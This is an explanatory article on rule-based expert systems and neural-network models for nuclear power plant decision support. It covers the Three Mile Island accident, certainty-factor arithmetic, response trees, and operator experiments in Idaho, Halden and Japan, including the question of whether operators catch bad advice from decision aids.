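# Expert systems in nuclear decision support: copying human judgement in rules, and how that compares with machine learning

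## What operators decide, and two ways to program a decision

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to reach conclusions about a particular case. Since the early 1980s, engineers have built expert systems for nuclear power plants to diagnose faults, follow emergency procedures and recommend actions. Nearly all of them are decision support, which means they inform or advise the person who decides but do not operate valves or pumps themselves. From the late 1980s, researchers also tried learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to example data. An operator's judgement rests on training, experience and a sense of which instruments to believe. It is unclear how much of that either kind of program can capture, or how anyone could check its advice before acting on it.

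### The reactor and the accident

A pressurised water reactor heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. Nuclear fission in the core's fuel rods produces the heat. Pumps push the water, called the coolant, past the rods and on to the steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water, which boils and drives the turbine. The coolant's circuit is called the primary system. A tank connected to it, the pressuriser, controls the pressure. Water fills the lower part of the tank and steam fills the top, and a relief valve above the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. Dropping control rods into the core stops fission almost at once, but the radioactive material left behind keeps producing decay heat, at first about 6 per cent of the earlier output, so water must keep reaching the fuel after shutdown. In a loss-of-coolant accident, coolant escapes through a broken pipe or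 an open valve. If the water level drops below the top of the core, the fuel overheats and can melt.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor tripped, or shut down automatically, and the relief valve opened to let off pressure. The plant was designed to respond this way. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut.

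No instrument at Three Mile Island measured the water level around the core. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the staff assumed the core was covered if the water level in the pressuriser was high. That assumption failed when a valve at the top of the pressuriser stayed open. Pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level reading rose while the plant was losing coolant. The crew had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because pressure is then hard to control, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The valve was open for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted. The NRC reports no detectable health effects from the small releases of radioactivity.

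Other evidence pointed to the valve. The drain pipe leading from it was hot, but the crew discounted this because they had seen high readings there before, from a slight leak. Water was collecting at the bottom of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. More than a hundred alarms sounded within minutes, and the crew also had to deal with a separate fault, in which two closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes.

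### What a crew does after a trip

Emergency operating procedures are the written, approved steps that a control room crew follows after a trip or an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the older practice as having one procedure for each event analysed in the plant's safety report, mostly events with a single cause. In this event-based response, the crew decides what failed and then follows the procedure for that failure. If the diagnosis is wrong, they follow the wrong procedure, and there may be no procedure for two simultaneous faults.

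After Three Mile Island, the industry moved towards function-based response, in which the crew watches a few functions, such as core cooling, and restores any that is failing, whatever the cause. The NRC's *Task HF4*, a programme for upgrading procedures, aimed to let operators control an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new guidelines, found them promising in theory but raised the concern that quite different accidents can show the same symptoms to a crew watching only a few functions.

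Plants ended up using both. The NRC asked the South Texas Project for its complete set of procedures, and STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information* (2007) lists procedures including baseline event procedures, "status trees" for the critical safety functions, and procedures for restoring each function. A status tree is a short branching series of checks that ends in an assessment of one function.

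*Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), a procedure for a plant with four steam generators, illustrates the operators' work. Each step has two columns, one for the condition the crew expects and one for what to do if they do not find it. The first 14 steps are for immediate action. The crew confirms that the control rods are in and the neutron count is falling, that the turbine has stopped, that the emergency electrical supply is live, and that the emergency pumps are running if the plant needs them. At step 20 they check the relief valves. If one will not close, they shut the block valve, a backup on the same line. In steps 22 to 24 they check for signs of what kind of event has occurred. An uncontrolled fall in steam generator pressure leads to one procedure, radiation in the steam lines to another, and abnormal radiation, pressure or water level in the containment to the procedure for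 loss of coolant. The crew starts monitoring the status trees at step 27, or earlier if they leave for another procedure.

Under step 25, the crew may reduce emergency cooling only when four conditions hold at once: the coolant is well below its boiling point, the steam generators can carry heat away, primary pressure is stable or rising, and the pressuriser holds enough water. At Three Mile Island in 1979 the pressure was falling, so a crew applying this test would have left the pumps on.

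Steps in this form are already close to if-then rules, but the judgements they require are harder to write down. Operators have to decide whether a fall in pressure counts as "uncontrolled", whether a reading is normal for this plant on this day, and which of two disagreeing instruments is right.

Pollack (1982), writing for the New York Times News Service, reported that the displays at Three Mile Island had contained all the information the crew needed, and quoted David Cain of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, on "information overload". The NRC had just approved a rule requiring plants to gather the most important safety readings in a single display. A program that also interpreted the readings seemed a natural next step. *Expert systems and their use in nuclear power plants* later argued for such programs on the grounds that fatigue and stress affect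 people and that a large store of information is hard to search in an emergency.

The objections came just as early. In Pollack's article, Leo Beltracchi, a human factors engineer at the NRC, worried about whether the operator or the computer would be in control. S. Jerrold Kaplan, of the expert-system company Teknowledge, thought people had trouble imagining a program that could "make a mistake without having a bug in it". A program that copies an expert perfectly will also copy the expert's mistakes, even if it has no bugs.

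### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

*The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) describes the simplest design as a memory and an inference method. The memory holds facts about the current case, and the knowledge base holds rules supplied by specialists. Developers get these rules through knowledge elicitation, which involves interviewing specialists, watching them work or recording what they say as they work. The program's inference engine matches rules to current facts, draws conclusions and adds them to the memory, where they may satisfy the conditions of further rules.

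The engine can work in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the data and fires every rule whose conditions hold, then repeats the search with the new conclusions. In backward chaining, it starts from a question, such as whether the relief valve is stuck open, finds the rules that could answer it, and looks for the facts those rules need. If a fact is missing, the program can request it from the operator. Pollack describes this feature in an early reactor program by William Nelson of the research firm EG&G Idaho.

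Specialists rarely deal in certainties, and many early systems borrowed a way of handling doubt from MYCIN, a medical program for choosing antibiotics. One MYCIN rule, as Stefik and colleagues give it, has three conditions: a particular blood infection, a culture from a normally sterile site, and suspected entry through the gut. Together they are evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number that a physician chose. The arithmetic is simple:

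- Each condition has a value between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true).
- Conditions joined by "and" take the smallest of their values; conditions joined by "or" take the largest.
- A rule fires only if the result is above 0.2, and its conclusion then gets that result multiplied by the rule's certainty factor.
- The program collects evidence for and against a conclusion separately and adds the two with their signs.

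Four invented rules are enough to diagnose the stuck valve. A negative factor marks evidence against the conclusion.

| Rule | If | Then | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primary pressure is falling and pressuriser level is rising | coolant is escaping from the top of the pressuriser | 0.8 |
| 2 | coolant is escaping from the top of the pressuriser and the valve's drain pipe is hot | the relief valve is stuck open | 0.9 |
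| 3 | the panel light indicates a closed valve | the relief valve is stuck open | −0.3 |
| 4 | the relief valve is stuck open | close the block valve and keep the emergency pumps running | 1.0 |

Suppose that the pressure, the level and the panel light are beyond doubt, at 1.0 each, and that the hot drain pipe gets only 0.7, because the pipe has run warm before. The engine settles all the evidence about the valve before it tries rule 4. It then prints its reasoning trace, the list of rules and facts that produced the conclusion:

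```
RULE 1 fired   smallest of 1.0, 1.0 = 1.0    1.0 x 0.8 = 0.80
               coolant escaping from top of pressuriser: 0.80
RULE 2 fired   smallest of 0.80, 0.7 = 0.7   0.7 x 0.9 = 0.63
               evidence FOR valve stuck open: 0.63
RULE 3 fired   1.0                           1.0 x 0.3 = 0.30
               evidence AGAINST valve stuck open: 0.30
TOTAL          valve stuck open: 0.63 - 0.30 = 0.33
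RULE 4 fired   0.33 is above 0.2             0.33 x 1.0 = 0.33
ADVICE         close block valve, keep emergency pumps running (0.33)
```

The system only narrowly gives the right advice. If the specialist behind rule 3 had trusted the panel light a little more and chosen −0.5, the total would have been 0.13, rule 4 would not have fired, and the crew would have had no advice. The crew also gets no advice if an operator who is used to a warm drain pipe enters 0.2 for it, because rule 2 then fails to clear the threshold. In both cases the software works as programmed and reproduces the misjudgement of 1979. A reviewer can at least use the trace to find the error, by going to rule 3 and asking where the number came from.

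Stefik and colleagues report that such numbers are often criticised because MYCIN's designers made up their own arithmetic when probability theory already existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, would be the obvious replacement, but it needs figures for how often each symptom accompanies each fault. When those figures are scarce, the usual solution is to assume that symptoms are independent, which undermines the rigour that made the formula attractive. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a specialist's estimate may be the only number available.

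Reactors also do not meet the conditions under which the simplest design works. Stefik and colleagues list these as reliable data and knowledge, facts that do not change with time, and few possible answers. During a transient (a change away from steady operation, such as a pump trip or a pipe leak), "pressure is falling" may be true one minute and false the next. A hospital program that monitored patients on breathing machines handled such changes by rerunning all its rules whenever new measurements arrived and updating its expectations when the patient's state changed. Faulty sensors and faults that hide one another are harder to deal with. Some diagnostic programs assume there is only one fault, which was not the case at Three Mile Island.

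Large expert systems also cause problems. The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), the report of a 1996 specialists' meeting, calls rules a powerful and concise way to express knowledge, but warns that a backward-chaining system amounts to a decision tree that can grow enormously and become very hard to maintain. It also warns that expert systems can slow down as the knowledge behind a decision increases. A diagnosis is of little use to the crew if plant conditions have changed by the time it is ready.

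### The same decision from a learned model

A learned model would take the same readings and give a verdict on the valve without any of the four rules. The commonest type in this field is the neural network, which Uhrig (1989), in *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, describes as many simple, highly interconnected processing elements. Each element multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

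*output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

Here the *x*s are inputs such as pressure and level, and the *w*s and *b* are the parameters. Developers give the network many recorded or simulated transients, each with its correct diagnosis, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's answers are close to the correct ones. The IAEA's 1998 report calls this "learning by example". Given falling pressure and a rising level, a trained network might output 0.94 for "relief valve stuck open". That figure comes from all the parameters acting together, not from a rule someone wrote, and an individual parameter may mean nothing to an engineer.

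| | Expert system | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge comes from | Specialists, procedures and manuals, by way of knowledge elicitation | Example data, from plant records or simulators |
| How developers change it | They edit, add or delete rules, then check the effect on the remaining rules | They change the examples or the training and fit the parameters again, which can alter answers that were right before |
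| What a reviewer can inspect | Each rule, and the reasoning trace behind each conclusion | The parameters, the training data and the test results; any account of a single output is an after-the-fact explanation from a separate method and may not match how the output arose |

Rules are easier to inspect than a learned model, but a readable rule can still be wrong. The trace above shows that rule 3 carried a weight of −0.3, but not why a specialist chose that weight or whether another specialist would have agreed. A learned model does not require anyone to put a hunch into words, which helps when the best operators cannot explain their judgements. It does need examples of the accident in question, and those mostly have to come from simulators.

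Engineers check both kinds of software by verification, which establishes whether the program meets its specification, and validation, which establishes whether it does the job it is meant for. Uhrig saw that both are difficult for expert systems, because a program that reasons with uncertain or incomplete data can have more possible states than anyone can test. According to the IAEA's 1998 report, nobody had yet fully developed a reliable method for verifying and validating expert systems, and what regulators should accept instead is still an open question.

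### The first wave

In a late-1980s survey that Uhrig cites, Bernard and Washio identified 287 expert systems for the commercial power industry, with 145 in the United States, 71 in Japan, 29 in France and 42 elsewhere. Decision support was the largest group at 20.5 per cent, followed by real-time diagnosis at 15.0, maintenance at 12.2, plant management at 10.1 and control at 8.7. Engineering tools and plant design had 7.3 per cent each. Uhrig treats these shares as potential applications, so the survey measured effort more than use.

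The IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), a report on a 1988 meeting, lists motives beyond accidents. These include the hope of preserving retiring workers' expertise and passing specialists' knowledge to less qualified staff, as well as improving safety and reliability. Its contributors ruled out any system that would replace a person or have authority over one. They also complained of an "often observed casual approach to system development" and wanted knowledge bases to have the same quality control as other plant software.

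The expert systems in actual use were more modest than the survey suggests. Uhrig observed that most of them, particularly in the United States, were outside the control room or served people other than the reactor operators. They planned the order of fuel movements, checked compliance with operating limits, scheduled maintenance shutdowns, gave advice on welding and helped with training. Only a few dealt with operators or control room procedures. Those were harder to build, and they raised the risk of over-reliance, in which a user follows the program's advice and ignores contradictory indications, much as the crew in 1979 trusted a panel light despite the high temperature of a pipe.

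Uhrig nonetheless thought the control room applications were essential, because expert systems could do little for safety without them. But US utilities seemed reluctant to install anything that might interact with safety-related systems, the regulatory class of equipment and software that a plant relies on to shut down the reactor, cool it or contain its radioactivity.

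## Two accident advisers tested on operators: the Idaho response tree and Halden's DISKET

REACTOR, an early program by William Nelson, could ask the operator for a missing fact. In 1982 Nelson was still developing it at EG&G Idaho, which did research at the US government's Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. In his paper *REACTOR*, Nelson (1982) compared a plant's operating crew to a doctor. A reactor needs little care when it is running normally, but in an emergency the crew has to diagnose the problem and treat it quickly, and the wrong diagnosis or treatment could have severe consequences.

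Nelson wanted REACTOR to help with both diagnosis and treatment. The NRC later sponsored two experiments on the response tree, the part of the design that recommends a treatment. In 1991 researchers in Norway tested operators with DISKET, a Japanese program that helps with diagnosis. Only tests with operators can show whether such a program is useful to them, because it can apply its rules perfectly and still be of no help in the control room.

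### Acting with and without a diagnosis

REACTOR used what Nelson called event-oriented and function-oriented strategies. With an event-oriented rule, the program might infer that a pipe had broken inside the containment if primary pressure was falling and containment pressure was rising. If no known accident fit, it switched to the function-oriented strategy and looked for equipment that could restore whichever function was in danger.

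Tye and Amrouni had the same order of preference for their Canadian program. *EXPRIME* describes two versions of their expert system for loss-of-coolant accidents, one event-based and one that responds to symptoms alone. They thought the event-based version more promising and kept the other as a possible backup for when the first could not reach a firm diagnosis. They thought the symptom-based version was not really an expert system, because it needed no inference and only looked up the stored action for each symptom.

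The event-based version had to reason while the plant was changing. It kept a table of alarms and a running record of the most important readings from the past 30 minutes. When a major alarm occurred, such as low pressure in the primary system, it chained forward through its rules, starting with the alarms. The computer, an IBM PC-AT with a little over two megabytes of memory, could not run two tasks at once, so the program froze its record while reasoning and updated it in bursts.

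Whether a diagnosis counted as firm depended on a confidence figure. When two rules independently support the same conclusion, Tye and Amrouni convert each rule's confidence *C* into odds, multiply the odds, and convert the product back:

*R = C / (1 − C)*

*R(total) = R₁ × R₂*

*C(total) = R(total) / (1 + R(total))*

In their example, rules with confidence 0.8 and 0.75 have odds of 4 and 3. The product is 12, so the combined confidence is 12/13, or about 0.92. Unlike MYCIN's arithmetic, this method has a basis in probability theory. It gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the accident was as likely as not to begin with and the two pieces of evidence are independent. Neither assumption is safe in a reactor. If both rules rely on the same faulty pressure gauge, the program reaches 0.92 from a single bad reading. The formula can also treat weak support as evidence against an accident. Adding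 a rule with confidence 0.4, which its author meant as slight support, to one with 0.8 lowers the combined confidence to 0.73.

The shared gauge matters most for the symptom-based fallback. The fallback helps when the program cannot reach a diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis to which the program assigns high confidence would never trigger it.

*Human Factors Review for Severe Accident Sequence Analysis* (Krois, Haas and colleagues, 1985) describes a weakness in function-based response at Browns Ferry Unit 1. In this boiling water reactor, the water around the fuel boils and also slows the neutrons that keep fission going. The study examined an accident in which the control rods fail to enter the core after a transient. Under the new symptom-based guidelines, the crew had to lower the water to the top of the fuel and hold it there, because less water means less power. In every other accident,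 the same guidelines required the crew to bring a low water level back up. The same reading could therefore require opposite actions, depending on what had gone wrong.

Analysts working with Krois and colleagues wanted a separate procedure for this accident, assuming that crews would recognise it quickly. Krois and colleagues were less sure that this would be enough, because the action went against basic practices that operators had learned in training. They suggested more training and changes to the control room, and asked what other special cases a detailed analysis might reveal. The same question applies to a program like REACTOR, whose function-oriented strategy can do without a full diagnosis only if someone has already found the accidents that the usual remedy makes worse and written them in as exceptions.

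### How a response tree chooses an action

Nelson introduced the response tree to represent expert knowledge. It is meant to help operators align a piping system when some of the equipment or its power supply has failed. Aligning the system means setting the valves and starting the pumps so that water takes the intended path.

A small invented tree illustrates the method. Suppose the crew needs to inject coolant and specialists have ranked three routes. The third uses the charging pump, a smaller pump that tops up the coolant during normal operation.

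| Rank | Pump | Valve | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | emergency pump A | valve A | supply 1 |
| 2 | emergency pump B | valve B | supply 2 |
| 3 | charging pump | valve C | supply 1 |

A route is available only if its pump, its valve and its power supply all work. The program checks the routes in order and recommends the first available one. When equipment fails, the recommendation changes as follows:

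| What has failed | Routes still available | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3 | route 1 |
| pump A | 2, 3 | route 2 |
| pump A and valve B | 3 | route 3 |
| supply 1 | 2 | route 2 |
| supply 1 and valve B | none | no route; restore supply 1 or valve B |

The program gives the same advice whether the plant loses pump A or supply 1, but the crew has fewer options left in the second case. The charging pump is still in reserve if pump A is lost, whereas losing supply 1 leaves only route 2, so the crew has good reason to start work on the supply at once. A display that printed only "use route 2" would hide this difference, which is a reason to show operators the whole tree.

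A tree this size is easy to audit. It has eight components (three pumps, three valves and two supplies), and if each either works or does not, there are 256 possible combinations. An engineer could list them all and check the recommendation for each. No single failure removes every route, and only three of the 28 possible pairs of failures do, all of which include supply 1. Uhrig's worry about programs with more possible states than anyone can test does not apply at this scale, but a tree with 30 components would have over a billion combinations.

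Checking every combination does not prevent two kinds of error. First, the ranking is a specialist's judgement and may be wrong for a particular accident. At Browns Ferry, raising the water level was the wrong action, but a tree built for that purpose would still have recommended the best way to do it. Second, the program relies on instruments for each component's condition, and these can be misleading, as the panel light was at Three Mile Island. If an indicator shows valve B as open when it is stuck shut, the program will recommend a route that delivers no water. Designers can guard against this by measuring the flow in each route, so that the program marks a route as failed if no water arrives soon after the crew starts it.

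### The Idaho experiments

EG&G Idaho turned the idea into a prototype, the Response Tree System. According to *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* (1984), the prototype assessed the state of a reactor system after an accident and recommended corrective actions. It used data from a computer simulation of the reactor and displayed colour graphics, and operators controlled it through a transparent touch panel.

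The first experiment, in 1983, tested 28 reactor operators. They had to align a system to inject coolant and stop a rise in temperature in a simulated reactor. *Response tree evaluation*, the report on this experiment, found that operators performed no better with the response tree than without it.

Only twenty-eight people took part, so the result does not prove that the aid was useless. If the operators had worked in two equal groups, the experiment would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting the tree's effect only if that effect was large, shifting average performance by slightly more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). An effect about half as large would have been enough if every operator had worked under both conditions, but either design could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the experiment did not support the assumption that correct advice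 on a screen would make a crew better at its job.

Verification would not have revealed this. An engineer can confirm that a response tree picks the right route in every possible state, but the 1983 finding concerns what operators do with the answer. Perhaps they could already find a working route from the ordinary instruments about as fast as they could read it off the tree, in which case the aid is only worth having for harder problems. Or perhaps using the extra screen took as much time as it saved, in which case the aid needs a better display or less work from the user.

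EG&G Idaho's second experiment tested an enhanced version, the automated response tree system. It was again a controlled comparison and used trained reactor operators as subjects. The report on it, also called *Response tree evaluation* (1985), compares its quantitative results with those of 1983, but the summary does not include a conclusion on whether the automated version helped. The NRC wanted the project to provide a technical basis for guidelines and criteria for computerised decision aids in general, since utilities and manufacturers could be expected to propose others. *Operator aids and expert systems in user computer interfaces* (1986), a retrospective on the research, still called the system a prototype.

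The researchers in the first experiment considered its lessons for designing and evaluating computer aids more important than its result. A related study of a much simpler aid, from the same laboratory, illustrates one of those lessons. Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, tested four formats for the single safety display that the NRC had begun to require: bars, meters, a star-shaped diagram, and a map of pressure against temperature. Operators from the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, a research reactor in Idaho, controlled a simulated plant from a touch-sensitive panel on a screen. Some also had one of the four safety displays, while others had only the panel.

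The operators faced six transients, including a burst steam generator tube, loss of main feedwater, and a stuck-open spray valve in the pressuriser. Blackman and Gilmore measured how far the important readings strayed from their limits and for how long. They also scored each operator's actions against a branching diagram of the possible responses. On all the results, including trends, the operators did better with the control panel alone than with the safety display added.

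Blackman and Gilmore warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Their control panel put all the controls and readings for these transients on a single screen, so it was already a kind of safety display and did not resemble the panels in real control rooms of the time. They could not identify the cause, but suggested that operators might have lost time switching between two screens or had too little experience with the new one. They concluded that every safety display needs a thorough operational test.

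That recommendation is expensive to follow. In the same series of studies, the laboratory had tried cheaper methods, such as asking operators to rate displays and using a 93-item checklist. Blackman and Gilmore noted that neither method measures human performance. They rated interactive simulation as the closest to real control room work and the most expensive. A regulator relying on a checklist could approve a well-designed display, or an expert system with a sound knowledge base, without learning that operators do worse with it.

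### DISKET and the narrower search

Unlike the response tree tested in Idaho, which advises operators on what to do, DISKET diagnoses what has happened. DISKET (Diagnosis System Using Knowledge Engineering Technique) is a rule-based program developed by the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. It identifies a disturbance by its "fingerprint", the pattern of changes that the disturbance makes in the plant's readings.

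In the simplified example below, the knowledge base holds three fingerprints, and the last column shows a fault that its authors left out.

| Reading | Pipe break inside containment | Burst steam generator tube | Steam line break inside containment | Not stored: relief valve stuck open, first minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary pressure | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| Pressuriser level | falls | falls | falls | rises |
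| Steam generator pressure | steady | steady | falls | steady |
| Radiation in steam lines | normal | high | normal | normal |
| Containment pressure | rises | normal | rises | normal |

The stuck valve matches the pipe break and the burst tube on three of five readings each, and the steam line break on two. If the program always names the closest match, it will give one of two wrong answers. If it names the burst tube, a crew that follows it will turn to the steam generators while coolant keeps escaping through the valve. If the program requires at least four matching readings before it names a fault, it gives no diagnosis, which is less impressive but safer. Engineers can fix this case by adding a fourth fingerprint, but they cannot do that for a fault they have not thought of. Setting the minimum number of matches is therefore as much a safety decision as choosing the fingerprints.

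In the spring of 1991, researchers tested DISKET at the OECD Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. They used the project's full-scope simulator, which represents an entire pressurised water reactor plant. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators diagnosed disturbances better with DISKET than without it.

Operators using DISKET also followed a direct, narrow path to a diagnosis, while those without it searched much more broadly and with less focus. A crew with more than a hundred alarms sounding cannot look into everything, so a good suggestion about where to start saves time. But a broad search also turns up readings that do not fit the current theory. At Three Mile Island, the drain pipe and the bottom of the containment were not obvious places to look for someone worrying about the level in the pressuriser. If the program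 points to the wrong fault, operators who search narrowly will probably find less of the evidence against that diagnosis.

Results from another laboratory are more encouraging. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, held that nobody could predict the effect of such an aid. It might help operators by supplying causes and consequences, but it might also leave them with nothing to do except follow advice, or give them one more system to understand and check. The researchers built a monitoring and diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant and compared operators who used it with a control group who did the same task in a model of an ordinary control room.

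The aided operators did better on malfunctions with more than one cause and on malfunctions they had not practised in training. The first result is valuable because multiple faults are a weak point of event-based procedures and of many diagnostic programs. The second suggests that an aid can make up for gaps in an operator's experience. But a fault that is new to the operator may already be in the program's knowledge base, so this result is no evidence that operators can handle faults missing from the knowledge base, where they have to supply the knowledge themselves.

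### Will the operator catch bad advice?

Whether a person notices a bad recommendation depends on how the advice affects that person's own checking. Developers often answer worries about wrong advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as the contributors to the IAEA's 1988 meeting insisted, but this only settles who is responsible.

Suppose, for illustration, that operators working alone diagnose 70 faults out of 100 correctly, and that a program diagnoses 90. If the operators' mistakes were independent of the program's, they would correctly diagnose seven of the ten faults that the program gets wrong. Now suppose that operators who have the program search more narrowly and correctly diagnose only two of those ten. Their overall score still rises from 70 to 92, as long as they accept all of the program's correct answers. An experiment that reported only the overall score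 would make the program look like a success and would not show the drop from seven to two.

The improvement at Halden could therefore have occurred whether operators checked the program's advice well or poorly. To find out which, researchers have to compare the trials in which the program was wrong with how unaided operators handled the same faults. The change in search strategy is a reason to expect that operators do somewhat worse with wrong advice than with none. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice automation bias, and have studied it in aviation, medicine and process control. Some operators, however, will distrust the program and work out the problem for themselves, so bad advice will slow them down but not mislead them. They will also benefit less from good advice.

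The type of advice also affects how quickly the crew can discover that it is wrong. If a response tree recommends a route that carries no water, the flow meter will show this within moments, and the crew can try the next route. A wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for much longer, as the crew's did at Three Mile Island. It may explain most of the readings, and acting on it may change the plant in ways that make the original fault harder to recognise. If the operator has time to read it, a reasoning trace can help by showing, for example, that the diagnosis rests on one doubtful gauge, which the operator can then check.

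Stress makes it harder for a crew to catch a program's mistakes. Tye and Amrouni thought that other developers had neglected human behaviour in accidents, and cited a 1951 study by Tyhurst of people in a crisis. About 15 per cent were organised and efficient, about 70 per cent kept functioning but were somewhat disoriented, and the remaining 15 per cent panicked or froze. Tye and Amrouni used these figures to argue for expert systems. The figures do support giving the crew help, but they also make it less certain that the crew will correct that help when it is wrong. If operators under stress need a program because they cannot be relied on to diagnose the accident, it is hard to see why they could be relied on to notice that the program has diagnosed it wrongly. Tests on a simulator may miss some of this effect, since the subjects know that nobody is in danger.

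A direct test would give operators an aid that is right nearly all the time, as a real one would have to be, and then wrong without warning. If it were wrong often, the operators would learn to distrust it and the test would overstate their vigilance. Each operator can therefore face only one or two bad recommendations, so the test needs many operators. With 28 operators, as in Idaho, and one bad recommendation each, seven misses would be consistent with a true miss rate between about 13 and 43 per cent. Even if all 28 caught the error, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten.

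## Copying particular people: Hanford's expert "clones" and the JOYO operator model

Someone had to supply DISKET's fingerprints and rank the routes in a response tree, work that computer scientists call knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* attributes the term to Edward Feigenbaum, who adapted it from Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering". In the usual arrangement it describes, engineers help experts build a system that other people later use for advice.

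Many nuclear expert systems combined knowledge from several sources. Uhrig describes an emergency-management prototype from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that drew on New York State's emergency plans and the knowledge of experts from two organisations, so it is hard to say whose judgement it copied. A few projects set out to copy identifiable people, which makes it possible to ask how much of each person's judgement the program captured.

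### Leo and Rawlins

The Fast Flux Test Facility, at the Hanford Site in Washington State, was a 400-megawatt test reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Romrell, Art and colleagues explain in *FFTF Fuel Handling Experience (1979-1986)* that its main purpose was to test full-scale core components for future reactors of the same kind. Refuelling meant moving experiments as well as fuel, and the plan for where to put them could change many times as the date approached.

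CLEO, the "Clone of Leo", was named after the refuelling expert it copied. Given the current and desired core arrangements, it listed the necessary moves in less than 30 seconds, while conventional methods took days or weeks. Uhrig took these figures from a private communication by S. E. Seeman about the work at Hanford. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Power* (1985) describes a Hanford refuelling adviser with the same inputs and outputs, though not under the name CLEO. Staff were running it alongside the old manual system during actual refuelling to judge its accuracy and usefulness.

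Refuelling suits this kind of copying because anyone can check the answer. Suppose a crew has to swap two fuel assemblies and has one spare position. The shortest plan has three moves: the first assembly goes to the spare position, the second goes to the first's old position, and the first goes to the second's old position. A reviewer can confirm that each move picks up an assembly that is there and puts it in an empty position, and that the plan ends in the arrangement the planners wanted. Leo was skilled at finding a good plan among the many valid ones, and a clone that lost some of this skill would waste time but would not put an assembly in the wrong place.

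The Hanford laboratory had also written a program that could do such checking. It compared another program's conclusions with a stored set of rules that a process must obey, and reported any rule that a conclusion broke. According to the US Department of Energy, the laboratory used it to check software that wrote operating procedures.

CRAW, the "Clone of Rawlins", did a harder job. Rawlins was an expert in diagnosing failures of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Some fuel pins contain a tag gas, a distinctive mixture that helps staff trace a leak to its source. When instruments detected this gas, someone had to interpret the signs quickly, at any hour. Uhrig calls CRAW an effective substitute when the resident expert was away, but does not report how often the two agreed.

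Other reactors had similar programs. *Defect Detective*, by Manzer, Anderson and So, describes one that the Canadian company AECL used to interpret data from four CANDU-600 power reactors. It assessed the condition of the defect in each suspect fuel channel and recommended which fuel to remove first, balancing the cost of refuelling too early against the radiation dose to workers. At Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, a program interpreted readings from nine sensors. *Expert system applications in support of system diagnostics and prognostics at EBR-II* says its display helped operators decide whether they were still within the plant's rules for running with failed fuel.

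### Thinking aloud at JOYO

In Japan, Miki, Endou and Himeno (1991, *Development of Operator Thinking Model and Its Application to Nuclear Reactor Plant*) set out to model how an operator thinks when a plant behaves abnormally, and then to build a program that would take over the operator's role rather than a single task. They argued that past accidents had shown misjudgement and wrong actions to be an important threat to safety, and that replacing the operator would make human error less likely. The contributors to the IAEA's 1988 meeting had ruled out this kind of replacement.

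The researchers used the full-scope training simulator for JOYO, Japan's first experimental fast breeder reactor, which is also cooled by sodium. They chose malfunctions that an expert would have to think about but could still diagnose. In the case they describe, one operator and one supervisor faced a sodium leak in one of the main cooling loops. The leak detectors had failed, and so had the sensors that compared the speeds of the two main pumps.

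The researchers recorded what the two people said, filmed their actions and the control panel, and saved the plant data. Afterwards they interviewed the operator to fill gaps in the recording. They put everything on a common time scale and cut the speech into the smallest segments that carried meaning. They classified each segment by its basic type of thinking and identified the knowledge behind it. The entries below are invented, but the headings follow the researchers' analysis sheet.

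| Heading | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Plant data | sodium level falling slowly |
| Behaviour | operator checks the leak panel twice |
| Speech | "Level's dropping, but no leak alarm. Maybe the detector's dead." |
| Type of thinking | notices a conflict, then forms a hypothesis |
| Knowledge held before the session | a falling level usually means a leak; detectors can fail |
| Information held during the session | current hypothesis: a leak and a failed detector |

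From this material, Miki and colleagues concluded that operators diagnose a plant mainly by forming and testing hypotheses. A hypothesis covers the original cause, how bad the problem is and how it is spreading. Operators start from shallow knowledge, broadly the links they have learned between symptoms and faults. If that does not yield a suitable hypothesis, they turn to deep knowledge of how the plant works. They also picture the plant as a hierarchy of goals and the means of achieving them. They check the plant's condition periodically and deal with any emergency first.

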